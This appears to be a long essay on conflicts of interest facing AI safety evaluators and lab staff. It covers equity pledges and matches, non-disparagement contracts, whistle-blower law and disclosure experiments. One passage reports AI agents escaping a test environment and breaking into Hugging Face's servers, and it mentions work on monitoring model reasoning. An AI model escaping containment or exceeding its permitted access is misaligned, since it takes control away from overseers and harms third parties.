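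Under a rule on job talks, an evaluator who had applied to a lab or agreed to an interview would tell one designated colleague and move to work on a different company. This rule targets the right period. According to deHaan and colleagues, an earlier version of the study by Cornaggia and colleagues found that analysts who joined companies they had rated were tough raters until their last year before the move.

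But people may not comply. American stock analysts are supposed to disclose that they are seeking a job with a company they cover, and Lourie found no such disclosures. Few people want to tell an employer that they are trying to leave, so METR would have to promise that telling the designated colleague would not affect anyone's pay or promotion. METR could also check compliance afterwards by reviewing the past work of any evaluator who joins a lab. American law has required rating agencies to do this since 2010 when analysts leave for companies they helped to rate. METR could ask someone with no plans to move to reread the evaluator's last year of work on that lab, including any decisions not to run a test.

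## Does pledging the equity to charity remove the conflict?

A lab researcher can reduce how much she stands to gain from a high share price by pledging some of her shares to charity. Once she can no longer spend those shares, a fall in their value costs her little personally, but the charities she chose receive less. People disagree about whether caring about the charities' loss is also a conflict of interest.

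### How a pledge works

A pledge can be a statement of intent or a binding contract. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their equity, but the prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes reported. One Anthropic employee made a legally binding pledge to give half to charity. The employee also expected to donate most of the rest, but nothing enforces that, and people's plans change when they have children or fall out with their employer.

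Pledged shares often go into a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity. The donor transfers the shares, may deduct their value from her taxable income, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. She can't take it back, but no rule sets a deadline for passing it on. Thomas later thought that pledging half the equity to charities might have been a mistake, because the good done by political giving could outweigh the tax advantages and the company's match.

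Under a donation match, the company adds its own gift to the employee's. According to plan documents that Canelakes cites, Anthropic gives three shares for every share that longer-serving staff pledge and one for every share that newer staff pledge, and about half of its employees take part. The employee with the binding pledge said that Anthropic matches up to half of the equity of relatively early staff and up to a quarter for later staff. The terms seem to have changed around the start of 2025, but earlier staff kept the old ones. A researcher who leaves a nonprofit for Anthropic today would therefore get the smaller match. She may give away more than a quarter of her equity, but Anthropic would not match the excess.

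OpenAI refused for years to let staff donate their equity. *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the company told current and former employees with eligible shares that they could. Google DeepMind staff can generally donate their vested Alphabet shares. There is no public sign that either company matches equity gifts at anything close to three to one.

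### What a pledge does to the stake

Suppose an early Anthropic employee holds $10 million in shares and pledges half of them under the three-to-one match. She keeps $5 million and directs $20 million to charity, of which $15 million comes from the company. Pollard reports that Anthropic pays the match in Class N stock. According to Anthropic's prospectus, this stock has no votes but otherwise carries nearly the same rights as ordinary shares, so the match loses value when the share price falls.

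The table compares her with someone who pledges nothing and with a recent arrival who pledges a quarter under the one-to-one match. Each starts with $10 million in shares.

| | No pledge | Early employee, half at 3:1 | Recent arrival, a quarter at 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares she keeps | $10 million | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| Shares for charity, with the match | None | $20 million | $5 million |
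| Her loss if the price falls 30% | $3 million | $1.5 million | $2.25 million |
| The charities' loss | None | $6 million | $1.5 million |

The early employee has halved her private stake, but the total amount she and her charities have that depends on the share price has grown from $10 million to $25 million. The recent arrival has cut her private stake by only a quarter, and still stands to lose the equivalent of about eight years of the $283,000 cash salary in the earlier illustration.

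She also keeps a slightly larger private stake than the table shows, because her tax deduction depends on the shares' value when she donates them. A higher price saves her more tax.

A pledge can also make it harder to resign. If $2 million of the early employee's shares have yet to vest and she has pledged half of them, quitting in protest would cost her $1 million and the charities $4 million.

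If the co-founders give away 80% of their shares as planned, they will still hold about $28 billion of stock at the offer price of $83, or $4 billion each on average. That estimate uses their combined holding of roughly 1.69 billion shares, as reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). They could give away far more and still help decide how the founders' controlling share votes, because each needs to keep only 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing, according to Sataua.

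### Whether a charitable stake can bias someone

Defenders of pledges say they remove the selfish motive, which is mostly true for the pledged shares. Someone who wants money for malaria nets presumably also cares about the people a dangerous model might kill, so she has much less reason than an ordinary shareholder to knowingly risk their safety for a higher share price. A binding pledge is therefore a fairly good remedy for researchers deliberately shading their conclusions.

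Critics reply that an employee who has pledged her equity still wants the company to succeed, for the sake of good causes, and that this may bias her without her noticing. Suppose her charities save a life for every $5,000. The $6 million that the early employee loses would then have saved 1,200 lives. Faced with an ambiguous test result, she could tell herself that a false alarm might prevent that many people from being saved. She would probably be quicker to distrust a worry about her own savings, because she would be ashamed of it.

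A careful altruist should weigh those 1,200 lives against the chance of a disaster, which she is trying to estimate from the test. She counts the lives twice if thinking about them also makes the reassuring reading of the test seem more likely to her.

A short calculation suggests that a generous person may care more about the share price after pledging than before. Let *w* be the value she places on a dollar for her charities, compared with a dollar for herself. Without a pledge, the 30% fall costs her the equivalent of $3 million. With the early employee's pledge it costs

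$1.5 million + *w* × $6 million

which is more than $3 million whenever *w* is above 0.25. Under a three-to-one match, each dollar she gives up produces four for charity, so the pledge appeals to her on charitable grounds only if *w* is at least 0.25. Anyone who pledges purely to help the charities will thus have at least as much at stake as before, by her own lights. The same holds for the one-to-one match, where both thresholds are 0.5.

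The result doesn't cover people who pledge for tax reasons or to look good, and it assumes every dollar is worth the same to the researcher. In practice the first few million dollars, which she keeps, probably matter most to her because they buy a home and the freedom to quit.

Thomas would say that none of this makes much difference, because colleagues with far larger holdings will fund similar causes anyway. The totals support Thomas on scale. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that staff have pledged about $23 billion in shares and that the match will add $53 billion. The early employee's $20 million is less than 0.03% of the combined $76 billion.

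How much her pledge matters depends on what she wants to fund. If she favours global health, other staff will probably give it billions whether or not she holds any shares. If she favours wild animal welfare research, few colleagues may share her interest, and her $20 million could be a large part of the field's income.

If Thomas is right, paying an evaluator in cash does not remove the charitable motive, which even someone who has never worked at Anthropic may have. Anthropic has strengthened that motive by contributing 5% of its shares to its Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch put at the $83 offer price. The next threshold would be near $124.50 a share, about 11% above the closing price on 2 December. At that price, 2% of the company is worth about $42 billion. An evaluator's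 finding that kept the share price below the threshold could delay that gift.

OpenAI's staff may have a similar motive, since Anthropic describes its fund as roughly analogous to OpenAI's foundation. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the two companies' stock market listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

An evaluator could reduce the charitable stake created by her pledge by having the donor-advised fund sell the shares as soon as it is allowed to. Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap*, written when the company was worth about $60 billion, describes another option. In its example, an employee puts $25,000 of stock into a charitable account, and a donation match raises this to $100,000. An outside donor puts $100,000 in cash into another charitable account, and they swap the stock for the cash. The employee can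 immediately fund MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, while the donor waits to sell the shares and fund charities he chooses.

The proposal was meant to get money to charities sooner, but it would also move the charitable stake from an insider to someone with no say over Anthropic's models. That is a real advantage if the insider is a risk evaluator. However, the employee's charities would give up any future growth. Anthropic's value has since risen about 25-fold, and the donor's charities would have received most of that gain. Employees who expect similar growth will be reluctant to swap.

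### What staff have given so far

Very little of this money has visibly reached a charity. Two days after the listing, Faisal wrote that none of the $156 billion in TechCrunch's full estimate had yet been given. That estimate covers the Public Benefit Fund, staff pledges and the match. One reason is the lock-up on employees' shares, and the co-founders' lock-up can last a year.

The figure of $23 billion in staff pledges is also uncertain. Anthropic disclosed that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, and TechCrunch worked backwards from that number. Staff have pledged about 183 million shares if every pledge earned the three-to-one match, or about 550 million if every pledge earned one-to-one. Fore's estimate of $232 billion in employee holdings at the offer price implies about 2.8 billion shares. On those figures, staff have pledged between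 7% and 20% of what they hold, probably nearer 7%, because early staff have the most shares and the better match.

So even if every pledge is binding, Anthropic's employees as a group still have at least four fifths of their private stake. Some may give more without a match, as the employee with the binding pledge intended to.

That employee had spent much of 2025 helping colleagues plan their donations, and said the colleagues had already taken some very substantial steps, most of them still confidential. Many of those who could sell shares in earlier rounds had apparently used the proceeds to exercise more options, because this would let them give much more later if the company grew. This may well have been the best way to raise money for charity, but it also meant that people who wanted to give their wealth away were putting money from their share sales back into the company.

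Most of the publicly visible gifts came from Anthropic itself. In November it pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other local causes. Gifts like these do not change employees' own holdings.

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, outside investors in Anthropic who fund Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked), moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson whom Pollard cites. They presumably no longer have a private interest in those shares, but they may still have a charitable one if the nonprofit holds the stock.

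### Donations to the organisations that assess the labs

Many Anthropic employees care about AI safety, so some of their donations will probably go to organisations that study or criticise Anthropic. An evaluator at one of these nonprofits could then depend on Anthropic's share price even if she owns no shares, because a fall in the price would reduce donations to her employer.

METR says it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", and its *Why donate?* repeats the rule next to the donation link. The words "at the direction of" matter because a grant from a donor-advised fund legally comes from the fund, even when a lab employee recommended it. METR seems to have tightened its policy. In a fundraising appeal that appears to be older, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers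 and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

The refusal could cost METR a lot of money. Barnes wrote in the same appeal that fundraising partly limited METR's hiring, and lab employees are among the people most likely to value its work. METR may also find it hard to keep all lab money out. Its supporters include pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, which Faisal names as a likely recipient of donations from Anthropic's staff. It is unclear whether METR's rule would cover a grant that a pooled fund's managers chose to make with an employee's donation.

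A writer in the effective altruism movement argued in 2026 that this problem extends to the whole field. The movement encouraged people to work on AI safety, and some of them joined AI companies and became rich there. They will now fund the organisations that are supposed to oversee those companies. Even without instructions, if most donors work at the same place and read the same things, they will tend to support evaluations and research that fit with Anthropic carrying on, and to pass over groups that want it to stop. The writer compared this to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs, which is a problem even when the drugs are good and the researchers honest.

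The worry is reasonable given the size of the sums. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. TechCrunch estimates staff pledges and matches at $76 billion, and 5% of that would be $3.8 billion.

The writer conceded several points. Governments in Britain, the United States and the European Union are spending more on AI safety, and foundations with no ties to effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to fund the field. METR already receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute and from a small contract with the European AI Office. Grantmakers may have safeguards that the writer didn't know about. Anthropic's employees disagree with one another, so some may fund the company's critics. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, though presumably ones the company can accept.

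A reader added that employees may have held these views before they joined, because Anthropic attracts and hires people who already believe in its approach. In that case, donations would be just as lopsided, but the shares would have given these employees more influence without changing their minds.

METR's refusal of donations from lab staff protects its own findings better than it protects the field. If other evaluators accept these donations, they can hire faster than METR, and more of the field's work will come from organisations that depend on lab wealth. The writer similarly predicted that within five years METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it found substantial government or other non-industry money. The writer also expected Anthropic equity to supply more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and organisations that call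 for binding limits on AI development to grow more slowly than average.

METR's growth is a weak test, as the writer admitted, because one organisation can thrive or struggle for many reasons. The 40% prediction is a better test, but the writer had no figure for the present share. Outsiders may never be able to calculate that figure, because donors can give anonymously through donor-advised funds. Safety nonprofits could help by publishing each year how much of their income came from lab staff, including money received through pooled funds.

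## Contract terms that tie equity to silence

Even if a researcher's shares don't bias her judgment of a model's dangers, she may keep quiet about those dangers for fear of losing the shares. An exit contract may let her keep her equity, or pay her extra, only if she promises not to criticise the company. A private company also decides who may sell in a tender offer, so it can leave a critic with shares she cannot sell. Employees who resign or lose their jobs normally forfeit their unvested shares.

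A departing employee loses unvested shares even without a special contract clause. In the earlier illustration, a researcher's four-year grant was worth $11.3 million after a fivefold rise. About $236,000 of it vests each month, which is ten times her monthly cash pay. If her employer dismisses her or she resigns in protest after two years, she loses about $5.7 million. Vested options can lapse too, because company plans commonly give departing employees only about three months to pay for the shares.

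A non-disparagement agreement restricts speech more than an ordinary confidentiality agreement. A confidentiality agreement protects secrets, such as how a company trains its models. A non-disparagement agreement can also stop a former employee from saying that she thought the company's published safety plan was poor.

### OpenAI's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AI that could match people at most work. In its exit papers, OpenAI asked him to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. The company could cancel the vested equity of anyone who did not sign within 60 days.

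Kokotajlo refused to sign. The equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and the New York Times later put its value at roughly $1.7 million. OpenAI was asking him to stay silent to keep pay he had already earned.

Vox made the terms public on 17 May 2024. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported. Even after signing, departing staff would lose all their vested equity if they later criticised OpenAI, according to a letter from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, to its chief executive, Sam Altman.

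Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in the papers, and that he had not known about it. According to Gizmodo, Vox published documents four days later showing that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity provisions. Altman's signature was on a document from April 2023. This doesn't prove that he knew about the provision, since people sign company paperwork without reading every clause. But the provision appeared in the founding documents of the entity that held staff equity, so it was not a stray line in a template.

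The same documents showed how OpenAI got people to sign. Some exit offers expired after seven days, leaving little time to find a lawyer. The company also told at least one former employee that people who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers. OpenAI could therefore have kept Altman's promise to leave vested equity untouched and still made that equity nearly worthless to its owner for years.

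On 23 May OpenAI reversed its policy. In a memo to former staff, the company said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed (NBC Los Angeles, 2024). It also released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Such mutual agreements tend to go to senior people who can negotiate, and outsiders suspected that some of the OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic had them. Kokotajlo presumably kept his equity, but he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign.

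In June OpenAI said that former employees could sell in its tender offers on the same terms as current ones. A group of US senators then asked it to commit to removing any other terms it could use to punish critics, such as exclusion from tender offers. OpenAI replied in writing that it "has never canceled a current or former employee's vested equity", but did not address exclusion from tender offers.

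OpenAI's record of never cancelling equity is weak evidence that the threat did no harm, because the company would not need to carry out a threat that had already kept people quiet. Suppose a former employee has $1.7 million in vested equity, which is most of her savings, and thinks she has a one in ten chance of losing it if she criticises OpenAI. Her expected loss is $170,000, but the risk would probably deter her more than a certain loss of that size. However, many of the people who signed may never have wanted to criticise the company, and some may have forgotten the clause.

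Former OpenAI staff had taken jobs in AI policy and evaluation elsewhere, where others relied on their opinion of the labs. If one of them said little about OpenAI, outsiders could not tell whether she had no complaints, was keeping ordinary secrets or had promised not to criticise the company. Showing that the contract had kept her quiet would require evidence that she knew of a problem she could otherwise have mentioned. People who are free to speak can more easily say so. Cullen O'Keefe, who left OpenAI for the nonprofit Institute for Law & AI, stated publicly that he was not under a non-disparagement obligation.

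### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, as an outside critic alleged in the summer of 2024. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, gave the company's first public account in July. He said that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity. It had included standard non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had begun removing them on 1 June. McCandlish said that people who had signed were free to disclose it, though some agreements had been unclear about this. He also said that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

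Former staff disputed that the secrecy terms had merely been unclear. Anthropic then corrected its account and released the people bound by the terms. The release protected them better than the company's first promise, which made an exception only for safety concerns. Someone relying on that exception has to guess whether the company will agree that her criticism is about safety, and may stay silent as a result.

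Severance pay is new money, so someone who turns it down keeps everything she has already earned. OpenAI's threat to take away pay that people had worked years for was much more coercive. But severance usually goes to people the company is pushing out, who may have the most to criticise. Anthropic's secrecy terms, like OpenAI's, also left outsiders unable to tell who had agreed to keep quiet.

### Other companies

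Far less is publicly known about other labs. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some British staff to paid non-compete periods of up to a year, which delay a move to a rival but do not forbid criticism. There is no public evidence that it has made vested shares depend on silence. This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI's terms went unreported for years while its agreements barred people from mentioning them.

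A company may enforce such a promise. In 2025 Meta persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir criticising the company, under her 2017 severance agreement. She was not a safety researcher, but AI researchers who sign similar terms have reason to take them seriously.

### What the companies have promised since

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk. The signatories also asked the companies not to punish critics by interfering with any "vested economic benefit". That wording fitted the previous month's scandal but did not cover unvested shares, which may be all the equity a recent hire has.

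Anthropic partly met the letter's first request that October. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models improve, it promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause. OpenAI published a policy on how staff can raise concerns in the same month. Because a company can rewrite these policies, they protect people less than a signed release does.

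The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had also dropped the six-month wait before a new employee's first shares vest, partly so that newcomers would take risks without fearing dismissal before they owned any shares. The change helps someone who leaves in the first few months, but not a colleague with two years of unvested shares.

### What whistle-blower law covers

The open letter argued that ordinary whistle-blower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect reports of illegal conduct and much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, partly fills that gap by covering certain reports of catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law. The danger must be specific and substantial, and "catastrophic" means roughly that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause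 over $1 billion in damage.

The table compares SB 53 with two older laws and with the main federal proposal.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report, and to whom | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Lab employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53, to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to act | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees |
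| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (United States) | Employees of listed companies | Fraud against shareholders and certain other frauds, to federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor | Reinstatement, back pay and whatever else makes the employee whole |
| Public Interest Disclosure Act (Britain) | Workers generally | Crimes, breaches of legal duty and dangers to health or safety, mainly to the employer or a regulator | Compensation for losses, with no upper limit |
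| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | People who work for AI companies | Legal violations and serious dangers from AI, to regulators, Congress or the employer | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let staff report concerns anonymously and to update them monthly on the company's response. But it protects only people whose jobs involve safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger would have to rely on other laws. The protection also doesn't cover someone who takes a concern to a newspaper or to an outside evaluator such as METR.

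The Sarbanes-Oxley Act began to cover Anthropic's staff when the company listed in November. A researcher who reasonably believes that Anthropic has misled investors about the danger of a model can now report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission with protection against retaliation. OpenAI's staff do not yet have this protection because their company is still private. A separate federal rule already forbids any company from using contracts to stop people reporting possible violations of securities law to the commission. In July 2024 whistle-blowers accused OpenAI of breaking that rule. Senator Grassley (2024) then asked the company how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether it had removed the restrictive terms.

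Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect whistleblowers nationwide and stop companies from using contracts to waive those protections. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

None of these laws guarantees that a whistle-blower keeps her unvested shares. SB 53's whistle-blower provisions do not mention equity. A court might order the company to reinstate her, in which case vesting could resume, or might include the lost shares in her damages under another law. She has a stronger argument under Sarbanes-Oxley, which entitles an employee who wins her case to be made whole.

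Even then, she would have to show that she would have stayed until the shares vested, and the two sides would argue about their price. Anthropic's share price has swung so widely since the listing that the choice of valuation date alone could change her award by millions of dollars. She might also wait years for a ruling, with no salary from the lab.

She would also have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. Under SB 53, the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is demanding, but safety researchers handle sensitive material every day under rules that may be new or vague, so a company that wants to remove one can often find a breach. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the breach was the real reason or a pretext.

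### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how hard such a dispute is to settle. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni lost their jobs shortly before the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they described their careers and gave their side of the story.

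Wang, Balesni and Korbak started a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. All three had worked at independent organisations. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before returning in 2025 to OpenAI, where she had interned. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and the paper lists him at the AI Security Institute.

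Korbak and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

OpenAI said that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct involving several violations but gave no specifics.

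The researchers gave more detail:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
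- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

They also denied leaking information to the press about a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor. They wrote that the leak had hurt their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such models.

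*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. Someone hiding a breach would use that setting, but so would many people who care about security. All three deny having passed company secrets to outsiders.

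The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding details, including the privacy of the people it dismissed, but it has given outsiders nothing to check. The researchers' account is specific and partly checkable, but it comes from people with reputations to defend. Wang's case seems to have little to do with outside evaluators, which makes it harder to explain all three dismissals with a single motive.

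Korbak and colleagues said the rules for the investigation were still being written while they worked on it. If so, an employee could break a policy while doing what her managers seemed to want. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help future employees whichever account is true.

SB 53 would probably give the three little help if OpenAI's real objection was to their contact with METR or Redwood, since the law lists neither as a recipient of protected disclosures. Concerns they raised with managers could qualify for protection. Constantin reported that two unnamed OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. SB 53 seems designed to protect such internal warnings, provided the danger is grave enough and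 the employees' jobs concern safety.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked what the three had disclosed, to whom, and why the disclosures justified dismissal.

Neither the researchers' letter nor the ABC News report mentions equity. There appears to be no public information on how much each researcher held, how much had vested, or whether OpenAI offered them anything when they left. OpenAI's 2024 promise should protect any vested shares, but it does not cover unvested ones, which employees normally lose when they are dismissed.

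Researchers still at a lab know how much equity they would lose. An OpenAI researcher with $5 million in unvested shares who is unsure whether the rules allow a frank message to METR may decide not to send it, even if she thinks METR ought to know.

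## Do disclosure, recusal and divestment work?

A researcher who keeps her shares can tell people about them (disclosure) or stay out of decisions that affect them (recusal). She can instead sell the shares, give them away or turn them down (divestment). Many organisations start with disclosure because it takes little effort and nobody has to give anything up. Disclosure is meant to help people allow for an adviser's interests. Experiments suggest that people do this badly, and that disclosure can make the advice worse.

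### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same title describes it in detail. The participants were 147 Carnegie Mellon students. Some were estimators, who saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned up to $5 for guessing its value accurately. The others were advisers, who examined the jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and sent an estimator a suggested value. They did this for six jars, and the experimenters paid them for one chosen at random.

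Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The rest earned more when the guess was too high, with a maximum of $5.50 if it was more than $5 over. In half of the sessions with this conflict of interest, a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid. Each adviser also wrote down a private estimate and received a bonus if it was accurate.

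The six jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

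Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators allowed for some of this increase, but their errors still grew and their pay fell by about a fifth. The increase in error is statistically significant, while the fall in pay is borderline.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which they call moral licensing. She may also exaggerate more because she expects the estimator to discount her advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both explanations in further experiments.

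Advisers' suggestions exceeded their private estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was secret and by $7.10 when it was disclosed. The private estimates barely changed with disclosure, so most of the extra exaggeration seems to have been deliberate. If lab evaluators behaved the same way, disclosure would increase deliberate distortion and have little effect on bias they don't notice.

The coin task was flawed because people tend to underestimate how much money is in a jar, so inflated advice pushed their guesses towards the truth. With disclosure the average guess was almost exactly right, and estimators did worse only because their guesses were more scattered. Cain therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers wrote out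 the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,137 on average when it was secret and $255,394 when they disclosed it. This time disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly, but its effects on pay were similar to those in the coin experiment.

People discount too little partly because they find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. Cain and Moore showed 112 students figures that were 50% too high or too low before asking them to estimate quantities such as the size of the American population. Some students also read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The figures strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A manager who reads that a model has a 2% chance of serious misbehaviour may start from 2% even if she knows about the evaluator's shares.

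### When advisers can avoid the conflict

In the coin and house experiments, advisers could not choose how they were paid. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested whether disclosure works better when advisers can refuse the conflict of interest. The study first repeated the earlier result with 97 pairs. Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and knew that 409 were filled, while the partner saw only nine dots. The partner earned $5 for guessing the number of filled dots to within ten. The adviser earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

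Disclosure again made both the advice and the resulting guesses worse. Advisers suggested 29 dots too many on average when their pay was secret and 92 too many when they had to reveal it. Partners who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less, but their guesses were still 100 too high on average, compared with 14 too high for partners who saw no disclosure.

In the next experiment, with 101 new pairs, advisers chose between earning $5 if their partner guessed accurately and $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. When the choice would stay secret, 63% took the $10 scheme, which gave them a conflict of interest. When they would have to disclose it, only 33% did. The average suggestion was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it, and the share of partners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

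A third experiment used 248 university alumni as advisers. When the conflicted scheme was secret, 39% of them chose it, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory. When disclosure was optional, and partners would find out if an adviser had declined to disclose, 23% chose it.

These results suggest that disclosure can work by discouraging people from taking on a conflict of interest, even if it does little to help those who rely on their advice. Nearly everyone at a frontier lab receives shares, so readers learn little from a statement that an employee owns some. A lab could make disclosure more effective by offering its risk evaluators cash of equal value instead of shares and publishing who took it.

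But the sums in the experiment were tiny. Advisers who refused the conflict earned about $1.50 less on average than those who accepted it, whereas a lab researcher who turns down shares and gets nothing in return gives up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Evidence on doctors suggests the size of the sum matters. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises research on laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. In states with such laws, payments fell for doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose for those who accepted more. The federal law had little effect on average payments but concentrated larger sums on fewer doctors. A Massachusetts law had a better result, since doctors there prescribed less of several common types of drug. If lab staff respond as the doctors did, disclosure might persuade people with small holdings to sell while those with the largest keep their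 shares.

Sah argued in 2019 that disclosure reduces bias among advisers who work under a strong norm of putting clients first, as doctors do. If so, it could also reduce bias in AI safety, where many researchers have a similar sense of duty. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, were not persuaded. In some of Sah's experiments, they pointed out, the medical advisers knew which option was better for the other person, so recommending the worse one was plainly a lie, while the financial advisers could claim an honest mistake. In versions without this difference, they thought the evidence showed only that medical norms help disclosure reduce intentional lying.

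Cain and his co-authors had a similar objection to two other experiments, in which disclosure helped when the audience received feedback or could punish bad advice. The advisers in those experiments knew the right answer to within a narrow range, so any advice outside it was a detectable lie. Cain had an interest in defending his own earlier findings, but the objection fits AI evaluation well. An evaluator who reads an ambiguous test too generously is not lying, and years may pass before anyone can show that she was wrong.

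### What independent organisations require

Despite these weaknesses, most published rules for AI evaluators include disclosure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators at least signal potential conflicts of interest. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that some assessors may hold equity in an AI company or receive bonuses linked to its results.

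In a short public statement, METR promises to disclose any remaining conflicts in its reports, but it does not say how it treats a recruit who arrives from OpenAI with vested shares. Any such rule would probably be in its fuller policy. The recruit might have to sell the shares, avoid work on OpenAI's models or only declare the holding, and these options would protect METR's findings to very different degrees.

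Apollo Research keeps staff off evaluations of companies they have a stake in. It also refuses work whose payment depends on the result, and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates.

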